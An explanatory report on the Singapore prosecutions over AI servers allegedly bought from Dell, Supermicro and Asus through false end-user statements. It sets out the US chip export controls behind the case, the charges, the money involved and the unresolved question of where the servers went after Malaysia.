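# The Singapore Fraud Case over Nvidia-Equipped Servers and What It Shows about AI Chip Diversion

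## US chip controls, server sales and Singapore's place in the trade

The Singapore server fraud case is a group of criminal prosecutions over purchases of AI servers, which are computers built around several AI chips. Prosecutors allege that people running companies in Singapore lied to the server makers Dell, Supermicro and Asus about who would use the servers. Officials think the servers may have contained chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI processor market. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and nobody has publicly established where they ended up.

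Police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men the next day, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). By mid-November 2026, five people and six companies had been charged, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Hess's *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Alan Wei, one of the first three defendants, pleaded not guilty in July 2026. No convictions have been reported, and the allegations remain unproven.

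Computer makers ordinarily have little reason to care who ends up using their products, but these suppliers had one because US export controls restrict which goods may go to which countries and users.

### What the US rules restricted

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and of computers that contain them. Exporters now needed a government licence to ship a restricted chip, even if it was built into a server. BIS was worried about military use. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, it argued that AI models trained on such chips could help China design and use advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

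The revision took effect on 17 November 2023 and changed the technical test for controlled chips. BIS dropped one criterion, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could no longer take a powerful chip outside the rule by slowing its connections. A chip now fell under the controls if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its computing power relative to its size.

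BIS also extended the licence requirement to every destination under a US arms embargo and to other countries that it regarded as possible stops on the way to China. Mayer Brown's *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing* counts 40 additional countries with a heightened risk of diversion, which is the sending of controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explained that exporters also needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Sales to a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a licence, much like sales to the parent.

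| Recipient of the AI servers | US position from 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed destination | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| A company elsewhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places | Licence needed; no presumption of approval |
| Other users in the additional countries | Licence needed; BIS presumes approval |
| Other users in countries outside all these groups | No licence needed under these chip rules |

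BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that may receive covered US goods only under licence. A sale to a listed party could therefore require a licence even if the buyer's location did not.

Singapore and Malaysia appear to have belonged in the table's last row, though the evidence is indirect. In March 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) described the extension of chip curbs to most of the world, including Southeast Asia, as Washington's most recent step. That step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was still open for comment in February 2025, the last month covered by the alleged false statements to suppliers.

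So for almost all of the period, which began in November 2023, a Singapore company without a Chinese parent could apparently buy servers with Nvidia's best chips for its own use in Singapore or Malaysia without a US licence. Sending the same servers on to China required one, because US controls also apply to re-exports, which are shipments of American goods from one foreign country to another. BIS would have reviewed any application with a presumption of denial. Two identical orders could therefore face different licence requirements, depending on who would use the servers and where.

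### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia often doesn't deal directly with the company that will run its chips. It supplies them to firms such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which build the servers and sell them to data centre operators, either directly or, as Gao and Hawkins note, through intermediaries. Nvidia knows the server maker, which knows its own customer, but both can see little of what that customer does with the machines after delivery.

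The alleged fraud took place at the second of these sales. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) lists the deceived parties as Dell, Supermicro and Asus, not Nvidia. The force's earlier announcement, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), identifies the Dell entity as Dell Global B.V. (Singapore Branch), so in Dell's case both the buyer and the seller had a business presence in Singapore.

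Before shipping a server, a supplier has to work out whether the sale needs a US licence. It knows from its own records which chip is in the server and where the first delivery is going, but not who will use the server. For that it relies on an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who the user will be. The US government also expects suppliers to carry out "know your customer" checks. These can show that a company exists, has premises and can pay, but they are a poor guide to where the servers will be six months later.

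Such a declaration can contain a promise as well as a statement of fact. techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* quotes some of the charge sheets, in which police alleged a false representation that only the "authorised ultimate consignee" (the party at the end of the delivery chain) or end users would receive the goods. The supplier has to trust that the buyer has named the real user and will not pass the machines on later, because an honest buyer and a dishonest one would fill in the form in the same way.

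A large order from a little-known firm could seem plausible, because some companies buy AI servers to rent out computing power over the internet. Such a company needs many servers but does not need AI products of its own. In its 2023 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public to comment on the risks of these rental services.

After delivery, officials can carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter declared. Suppliers can also audit their customers. Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report in *The Information* that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. But such an audit can only find that a machine is gone, after it is too late to stop the sale. Police face a similar difficulty. In the Ministry of Home Affairs'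 *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister for home affairs and law told reporters that Singapore had no visibility beyond its own borders and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. A server maker is in a weaker position than the police because it can't seize documents, so it relies heavily on what the buyer says when placing the order.

### The 22% and the under-1% figures

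Two percentages came up repeatedly in early 2025, while US officials examined whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Both describe the three months up to October 2024, though one was alarming and the other reassuring.

Nvidia attributed 22% of its quarterly revenue to Singapore, which made a city-state of about six million people look like one of the largest markets for AI chips in the world. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry responded by quoting Nvidia's regulatory filing in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025). According to the filing, most of the shipments behind this revenue had gone to other places, and shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". Nvidia said that many customers use their Singapore offices to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western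 countries.

On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore of products sold by Nvidia accounted for less than 1% of the company's overall revenue (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). He added that large companies and the government were using most of these products in Singapore.

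The two figures are compatible because 22% is the share of revenue Nvidia billed to Singapore, and under 1% is the share from goods it shipped there. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 million of products in a quarter. An American cloud company orders $21.5 million of chips through its purchasing office in Singapore, for data centres in Ohio and Ireland. A Singapore bank orders another $0.5 million for a local data centre. Nvidia sends both invoices to Singapore, so it records 22% of its revenue there. Only the bank's order is shipped to Singapore, so deliveries there make up 0.5% of revenue.

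This is not suspicious in itself. Multinational companies commonly centralise their purchasing, and Singapore, whose trade is worth about three times its economic output, hosts thousands of regional headquarters. Jamus Lim, the member of Parliament who pressed ministers hardest on the 22%, described it as a product of legitimate accounting, though he thought the headline number could prompt action against Singapore. His exchange with ministers is in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

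"Less than 1%" could still mean up to about $300 million of hardware a quarter, based on the Nvidia revenue Lim cited of $91 billion for the nine months to October 2024, or about $30 billion a quarter. A bigger problem with applying the figure to this case is that it may not include the servers involved. Tan spoke of "products sold by Nvidia", but according to the police, the companies under suspicion bought their servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. Tan did not say in his main reply or his follow-up answers whether the ministry had counted servers from those firms, and the natural reading of his words is that it had not.

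In the same example, suppose $10 million of the remaining $78 million comes from a server maker that takes delivery of the chips at a factory outside Singapore. It builds them into servers and sells the servers to a Singapore trading company, which imports them and ships them on to Malaysia. A large consignment of Nvidia chips has then passed through Singapore, but Nvidia's own deliveries there are still 0.5% of its revenue because it delivered these chips to the factory.

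Goods in transit may have been left out of the count for another reason. In November 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) described a related inquiry into another Singapore company, Megaspeed. In that case, the servers had gone through to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". Such servers do not fit Tan's description of products at work in local data centres.

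The under-1% figure is therefore a fair reply to the assumption that a fifth of Nvidia's chips were landing in Singapore. But both it and the 22% figure are almost useless for measuring the route at issue in the fraud case. The 22% would be the same whether or not any Dell servers were sold dishonestly. Tan's answer is consistent with the police raids eight days later.

### Singapore law and other countries' controls

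Singapore has its own export controls, under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002. Tan told Parliament that the list of controlled goods follows four multilateral regimes, in which groups of countries agree to control the same items. The regimes, which include the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, deal mainly with weapons and with equipment that has both civilian and military uses. The American restrictions on AI chips are unilateral, and Singapore regards itself as under no legal obligation to enforce them. In the same debate, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan argued that some 200 countries could each issue their own export rules, and that a small trading state does better to uphold the rules many countries have agreed on and to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington.

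Ministers also expect companies to take foreign controls into account where those controls apply to their business, though this expectation is weaker than a duty. In its November 2026 statement, the Ministry of Home Affairs wrote that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round such controls "through fraud or dishonest practices". Transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to another, is legal and a large part of Singapore's economy. Ignoring a US rule would apparently not by itself break Singapore law unless the goods were also on Singapore's own control list, but lying to suppliers or customs officers might well break it.

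Shanmugam explained the server case on this basis at his press conference on 3 March 2025. He said that false statements made in Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offence under Singapore law. He described fraud as using false statements to induce people to act in a way they otherwise would not have. Police had opened the inquiry after an anonymous tip, without a request from the United States or any other government. Singapore Customs was also investigating possible breaches of two other domestic laws, the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act.

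Shanmugam called the case "unrelated" to speculation about the evasion of US chip controls. That is accurate for the offence, since the fraud charges do not allege a breach of American law, but the facts are harder to separate from the controls. If a US licence had never depended on the end user, a false answer to Dell or Supermicro about the end user would have done much less to induce a sale. Shanmugam also said that officials had assessed, without being certain, that the servers might contain items under US export control, and that Singapore would be happy to support an American investigation if they did.

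## The alleged false statements and the criminal charges

When Shanmugam held that press conference, very little was public about what the three defendants had allegedly said, or to whom. The charge sheets of 27 February 2025 did not name the supplier and called the servers only "the items", according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). Police and Singapore Customs had acted on the anonymous tip five days before the press conference, raiding the 22 locations and taking documents and electronic records. The Singapore Police Force was investigating 22 people and companies.

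On 6 March 2025, prosecutors identified Dell and Supermicro as the suppliers, and *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reported that investigators were examining 42 phones and computers. Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026. In July 2026 they charged the first four companies and named Asus as another supplier, and in November they charged a fifth person and two more companies.

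Two separate groups of people allegedly made the false statements. The groups are part of the same investigation and share one supplier, Supermicro, but police have not said that they worked together.

### Aperia's purchases from Dell, Supermicro and Asus

The larger set of charges concerns Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), which police call the Aperia Group. Alan Wei was chief executive, Jenny Lim was chief financial officer and Aaron Woon was head of sales. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, the three conspired to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus falsely that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers they were buying.

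Wei, Lim and Woon each face eight fraud charges over these statements. The companies also face eight charges in total because, the Singapore Police Force said in July 2026, the three made the statements as key officers of the companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) lists five charges against Aperia International, two against Aperia Cloud Services (II) and one against A-Speed Infotech. Neither the police nor the court reports give the number of orders behind each charge.

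Prosecutors have changed how they describe the alleged lie. In March 2025 they alleged that Wei and Woon had falsely promised not to pass the servers to anyone except the authorised recipients. By April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force, the allegation was that they had falsely named Aperia International as the end user.

Both versions concern what the buyer planned to do, so intent matters. A company that bought servers for its own use, then lost its main client and sold them six months later, would have broken its word to the supplier but would not have lied when it placed the order. To rule out such an innocent explanation, prosecutors will probably want evidence from the time of the orders, such as messages showing that Aperia already had a buyer for the servers. They have not made any such evidence public.

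### Luxuriate Your Life and the leasing claim

Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly made false statements to Supermicro on two occasions in November 2023. Police say he controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which wanted to buy servers. He allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee of the company and that it would hold the servers and lease them to other companies.

The leasing claim would have given Supermicro a plausible reason for the order, since rental companies need many servers. They also keep the machines, so the supplier still knows who has them. Police have not said what they think happened to the servers instead, or why it mattered whether Li was an employee. It may have mattered because a supplier checking a new customer would have asked more questions about someone who ran the company from behind the scenes.

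Li faces two fraud charges over these statements, as does Luxuriate Your Life. He also faces three charges that the Aperia defendants do not:

- Fraudulent trading, for knowingly taking part in running Luxuriate Your Life's business for a fraudulent purpose.
- Helping another person to get into a company's bank account without authority.
- Helping the director of another company to neglect his duty of reasonable diligence.

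The bank charge has also changed since 2025. *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025) described an allegation that Li himself had used a corporate account at the Singapore bank OCBC without authorisation on 19 June 2024 to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. In the July 2026 version, he allegedly helped someone else gain unauthorised access to the account. In both versions, prosecutors appear to believe that some of Luxuriate Your Life's money moved through the account of another company, which police have not named.

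### The resale of 917 servers

Until November 2026 the charges covered what the buyers had told their suppliers, and there was no public account of who received the servers after them. On 13 November prosecutors charged two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, which EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates to between May 2024 and February 2025. That would average about 22 servers per transaction and roughly one transaction a week.

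Shi faces 41 money laundering charges, apparently one for each transaction. The offence does not require cash to have changed form. The theory is that the servers were themselves the benefits of a crime because Aperia International obtained them by fraud, and that anyone who acquired them with reasonable grounds to believe this committed an offence. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) says Shi allegedly consented to laundering by the two companies. AsiaOne at one point calls this consent to the fraud, but it gives the maximum sentence for money laundering, 10 years per charge. Nobody has reported an allegation that Shi lied to Dell, Supermicro or Asus.

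These charges probably depend on the case against Aperia. If a court found that Aperia International had obtained the servers honestly, it would be hard to argue that Superphi and NJ Global Financial had acquired the benefits of a crime. The sales could also help to prove the case against Aperia, because selling 917 servers in about ten months looks much more like trading than like a change of plan that left a company with a few unwanted machines. The public reports do not identify which supplier made the 917 servers or which of the alleged false statements related to them.

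The figure of 917 is also the only count of servers made public so far. When a reporter asked for a number in March 2025, Shanmugam said he did not have a precise one. If each server held eight chips, a common design for machines that train AI models, the 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips. This total is a rough estimate and does not appear in the charges.

No public account of the charges gives a chip model or a number of chips. The police statements of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 do not mention Nvidia. The connection comes from Shanmugam. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, he told reporters that officials had assessed that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that he could not say so more strongly. Some later reports stated this with more certainty. Devaraj, for example, wrote that the minister had said the servers "most likely" contained items under US export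 control.

### The money

On 13 March 2025 prosecutors told the court that the case involved US$390 million (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025). Devaraj reported that about US$250 million of this related to Wei and Woon, and US$140 million to Li.

Dividing this money by the 917 servers would not give a meaningful price per machine. Li's US$140 million has no reported connection with those servers. The other sum, US$250 million, was an estimate that prosecutors gave 20 months before they charged Shi, when they had not yet named Asus as a supplier. They have not said which servers it covered, or whether it was what Aperia paid its suppliers or what it received from its customers. Wei's lawyer at the time, Shashi Nathan, said he wanted to see proof of the value.

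Prosecutors also said in March 2025 that they believed Wei had received a dividend of at least S$10 million, and Woon a bonus of at least S$1 million, from a company involved in the case. The money laundering charges of July 2026 are more specific:

- Wei allegedly used about S$38 million in criminal benefits towards a house worth about S$55 million, which Alkhatib reports that he bought between July and October 2024.
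- Wei also allegedly received about S$5.8 million in his personal bank accounts, including about S$3.2 million in criminal benefits.
- Lim and Woon each allegedly received about S$1.2 million in their personal accounts, including about S$1 million in criminal benefits.

Prosecutors therefore do not claim that all of this money was criminal. Police issued an order that prevents anyone from selling or transferring the house, but they have not confiscated it. They separately seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The "more than $56 million" in the title of the police statement is the combined value of these assets, not the amount the defendants allegedly gained.

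### What section 424B requires

The main offence is fraud by false representation under section 424B of the Penal Code, which came into force on 28 July 2023, about three months before the earliest alleged statements. Section 424B covers fraud connected with contracts for goods or services, while section 424A covers other fraud.

The text, which LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B* reproduces, sets out three ways to commit the offence: making a false representation, failing to disclose information that one has a legal duty to disclose, and abusing a position of financial trust. In each case the person must have acted "fraudulently or dishonestly". The server charges use the false representation part, so prosecutors have to prove three things:

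1. The defendant made a representation, for example that Aperia International would be the end user.
2. The representation was false.
3. The defendant made it fraudulently or dishonestly.

Section 424B applies whether or not the false representation was "material", meaning important to the person who received it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* says that, unlike in older cheating offences, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was deceived. The law firm Rajah & Tann's briefing *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) traces this to cases such as the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, in which banks made false statements but it was hard to identify a particular person who had relied on them and lost money.

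So prosecutors could win without showing that Dell believed Aperia, that Dell would otherwise have refused the order, or that Dell lost money. Shanmugam described fraud as a false statement that induces someone to act, which fits the ordinary idea of fraud, but section 424B requires less. The offence also doesn't depend on whether the servers contained restricted chips or reached China. If Aperia's officers knew that another company would be using the servers and dishonestly named Aperia as the end user, the offence was complete, even if all the servers are still in Malaysia.

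That makes the case easier to prosecute than a smuggling case, and it may explain how prosecutors could bring charges while the servers' final location was still unknown. Dishonesty is likely to be the hardest element to prove. The ministry said the law does not criminalise genuine business mistakes or contractual disputes where there is no fraud or dishonesty.

Shanmugam's press conference left unclear who had received the false statements. Asked what the lie was, he pointed to "customs-related documents" and said that inaccurate declarations about the servers' final destination would have defrauded Singapore's own agencies. But the charges filed four days earlier were for fraud on a supplier, as are all the fraud charges since. A trader could deceive a supplier without deceiving customs, for example by lying to Dell about who would use a shipment in Malaysia but truthfully declaring that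 it was going there. To prove a lie about the final destination, prosecutors would need other countries' records to show where the servers went after Malaysia.

Shanmugam did warn that the information was preliminary and that the charges might change. No charges have been reported from the separate customs investigation.

### The defendants

| Defendant | Role | Charges | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
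| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | 20 years per fraud charge, 10 per laundering charge |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | As for Wei |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | As for Wei |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud; 1 each of fraudulent trading, abetting unauthorised bank access and abetting a director's neglect of duty | 20 years per fraud charge; 7 years, 2 years and 12 months for the others |
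| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering | 10 years per charge |
| Aperia International | Server buyer and alleged reseller | 5 of fraud | Fine |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 of fraud | Fine |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 of fraud | Fine |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 of fraud | Fine |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Alleged buyers from Aperia International | Money laundering; number not reported | Not reported |

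The individuals could also be fined. The maximum terms are a poor guide to likely sentences because they have to cover the worst cases of each offence.

Dell, Supermicro and Asus are not in the table because prosecutors have not accused them of anything in this case. According to the charges, they received the false statements. In November 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs complained that Supermicro had given police only limited cooperation in the related Megaspeed inquiry, but it did not accuse the company of a crime.

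### The defence and the state of the case

Wei's lawyers at WongPartnership gave the fullest public answer to the charges on 6 July 2026. They said that Wei and the three Aperia companies would contest all the charges, and that they were cooperating with the authorities "so that the regulatory flux is taken into consideration". They added that the transactions involved suppliers and customers from the United States and elsewhere and had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. Alkhatib's report of the statement gives no further detail.

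"Regulatory flux" presumably refers to the changes in US chip controls. The rules did change during the period, most notably on 17 November 2023, the month of the earliest alleged statements. This seems a weak answer to the fraud charges on its own, because a change in American licensing rules cannot make a false statement about the end user true. It could matter more to whether the defendants were dishonest. If the suppliers' forms changed along with the rules, or used "end user" in a way that was unclear for a company with customers of its own, the defendants could argue that they misunderstood what the suppliers were asking. That argument would be easier to make about rented servers than about servers that Aperia had sold outright.

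Less is known about how the other defendants will respond. Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, opposed keeping him in custody in March 2025, arguing that police wanted the extra time for their own convenience and that nobody had called his client a flight risk. Prosecutors replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence, and the judge allowed another eight days of custody. A week later the court offered all three men bail: S$1 million for Li, S$800,000 for Wei and S$600,000 for Woon.

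Wei disputes the allegations, but reports differ on whether he has formally entered a plea. ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reported on 1 July that none of the four people then charged had entered one. Six days later, Hess wrote that Wei had pleaded not guilty, while Alkhatib, reporting on the 6 July hearing, mentioned only his lawyers' statement that he would contest the charges. Hess may have been describing the same statement.

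The court scheduled pre-trial conferences, at which judges and lawyers prepare a case for trial, for Wei and the three Aperia companies on 14 August 2026. No outcome or trial date has been reported. The latest reported hearing was the November one at which Shi was charged. More defendants could follow because the wider investigation remains open. On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would continue to investigate Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

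## Where the servers went after Singapore, and the DeepSeek question

Prosecutors have not publicly alleged a final destination for the servers, and they can win the fraud cases without showing one. The destination matters much more outside the courtroom, because the servers may have gone to China. The Singapore government has stated as fact only that they went to Malaysia. Shanmugam said at a March 2025 press conference that he thought there was some basis for assuming they had gone on from there, but that he did not want to speculate, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs transcript.

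### The Malaysian leg

Shanmugam was relying on the documents police had at the time. These presumably included export declarations, in which a company tells Singapore Customs where its goods are going. An export declaration is good evidence that a shipment left for Malaysia, but not of what happened to it after it arrived.

Malaysia has not confirmed that the servers arrived. Its trade ministry began investigating on the day of Shanmugam's press conference (Free Malaysia Today's *Miti probing case of Nvidia-powered servers shipped to Malaysia*, 2025). Three days later Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, told the upper house of parliament that no findings or reports indicated that the chips had moved from Singapore to Malaysia (Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*). His statement was preliminary, since police, customs and the communications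 regulator had only just started work. Their inquiry was still open on 25 March, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe*.

The most specific Malaysian finding is that local investigators found no evidence that the servers had reached the Malaysian data centre to which they had purportedly been sold. Tengku Zafrul had announced this earlier, according to Free Malaysia Today's July article *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). The finding is compatible with Singapore's account, because a lorry could have taken the servers across the border to a warehouse, an airport or a different data centre. If so, someone gave a false destination, but that alone would not show that the servers went to China.

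In July 2025 Tengku Zafrul also said that Malaysia had found no evidence of large-scale chip smuggling. This offers limited reassurance, because Malaysia collected little information about AI chips. Importing them did not require a permit and, until July 2025, neither did exporting them. In June 2025 the trade ministry confirmed that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (The Star's *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips* (2025)). Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) explains that data centres did not have to disclose their end users either. So throughout the period of the alleged false statements, a company could bring AI servers into Malaysia and send them out again without applying to the trade ministry. It would still have had to deal with customs, but investigators would have to pick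 out the relevant shipments from a large trade in ordinary computers.

The gap remained at the end of 2026. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Malaysia's current trade minister, Johari Ghani, said the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country.

Malaysian police opened their own investigation in April 2025, after US allegations of chip diversion. They are examining whether companies used Malaysia as a transit hub or worked through local proxies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In November 2026, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, would not say whether police had found evidence to support the allegations (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)). It is unclear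 whether the investigation covers the servers in the Singapore charges.

The two governments also appear to disagree about whether Singapore asked for help. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. On 13 November 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, though Teoh quotes him in the context of Megaspeed, not the whole case. The word "formal" may explain the difference. Police forces often share information informally, but evidence for use in court usually requires a request from one government to another for mutual legal assistance. Singapore may have made only an informal request, seeking help with its inquiries but not yet Malaysian documents to use in court.

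### Records that could show a further journey

To prove that the servers left Malaysia, investigators would need to follow individual machines. Suppose Dell sold a server with a known serial number to a Singapore company. A packing list might show that the server was in a consignment declared for Malaysia, and the delivery log at the Malaysian data centre would show whether it arrived. If it didn't, an air waybill might show that the same server left Kuala Lumpur a week later. Without the serial number, investigators could show only that some servers had arrived and some had left.

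| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, serial numbers and end-user statements | Dell, Supermicro and Asus | Which machines the buyer received, what chips they held and what the buyer promised |
| Singapore export declarations and packing lists | Singapore Customs and the exporters | When the servers left and their declared destination |
| Malaysian import and export declarations | Royal Malaysian Customs Department | Whether the servers entered Malaysia and left again |
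| Delivery logs and tenancy contracts | Malaysian data centres | Whether anyone installed the servers, and for whom |
| Waybills | Airlines, shipping lines and freight forwarders | The next stop |
| Repair and warranty requests | Server makers and Nvidia | Where a machine was later in use |
| Import declarations in the final country | That country's customs service | Arrival |

Singapore's police can seize only a small part of this evidence alone. In its November 2026 statement, the Ministry of Home Affairs acknowledged that the police could not rely solely on what companies had declared in Singapore and had to check it against records in the servers' places of origin and eventual destinations. If the servers ended up in China, Chinese customs would hold the best evidence of their arrival, but China has little interest in helping to expose the evasion of American chip controls.

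Investigators can allege more when they have this kind of evidence, as a case in Taiwan shows. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 Supermicro servers. They allege that 74 reached China, and customs officers intercepted the other 56, according to Gerut's *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer* (2026). The defendants allegedly used forged records of data centre inspections to get the servers cleared for shipment, so even a record that an inspector saw a server in place may need checking. Singapore has published no comparable count of servers that left Malaysia.

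### Supermicro and the American records

Supermicro's files matter to both halves of the Singapore inquiry. They could help trace the servers, and they should contain the statements buyers made when they ordered. Singapore complained publicly in November 2026 that it was having trouble getting the files.

The Ministry of Home Affairs said police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore's public prosecutor, raised Supermicro's "limited cooperation" at a meeting with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked for help in securing more. It said police repeated the request to the Department of Justice and the Federal Bureau of Investigation several times from September 2025, but by November 2026 had still received "limited information or assistance" about the company.

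Supermicro rejected the criticism. A spokesperson told Gerut that the company had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials and had voluntarily provided information to Singapore while "engaging with all requests". The phrase about Singapore is weaker, because a company can engage with a request and still hand over less than the police want. Both accounts may therefore be accurate. Neither side has published the requests or the replies.

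Supermicro also said that Megaspeed had never been its customer. Megaspeed could still have used Supermicro servers that another company bought first. The Singapore charges allege this kind of resale, but by Aperia rather than Megaspeed.

US officials have not publicly answered the complaint. Four days after Singapore made it, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement about Megaspeed, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in public reporting. They did not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests. One possible reason, though no US official has given it, is that American prosecutors have their own case, and prosecutors preparing for a trial are often reluctant to share evidence they may need. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others over an alleged scheme to send about $2.5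 billion in servers to China through a Southeast Asian front company. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, one co-defendant has pleaded guilty, and Supermicro describes itself as a victim.

The lack of records probably weakens the existing fraud charges less than it hinders any attempt to trace the servers' route. Prosecutors charged Li and the Aperia executives over statements to Supermicro, so they must already have some evidence of what the buyers told the company.

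### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud-computing company that was an Nvidia partner. Police and customs began investigating it in February 2025 over suspected false declarations related to server purchases. The investigation was part of the inquiry into several companies that led to the charges against Wei, Woon and Li. Singapore has not charged Megaspeed, and the Ministry of Home Affairs did not connect it to any of the servers in the existing charges.

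The servers in the Megaspeed inquiry also went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the buyers had declared. The shipments to Malaysia could be innocent, because Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, is a tenant at data centres there and brought in its own servers and chips, according to the trade ministry statement in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). If all the servers are still running in those data centres, the buyers' declarations may have been true.

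On 24 June 2025, BIS officials carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with the company's consent. Its chief executive, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was present. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport, because she lived in Hong Kong and might not have come back for further questioning. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from this visit, although the US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024. So for about four months the two governments were investigating the same company, when Singapore had already asked Washington for information about the wider case.

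In February 2026 police concluded, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026) reported that the authorities attributed this to the limited information they had received from the United States and elsewhere. The ministry's own statement includes both facts but does not explicitly connect them. The police conclusion concerns what prosecutors could prove, and police did not say that the declarations were accurate.

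Police found that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction, and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February 2026 and left that day. The investigation into Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began, so they are hard to interview and would be hard to put on trial.

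The Justice Department is leading the American criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. The departments promised to act against Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List.

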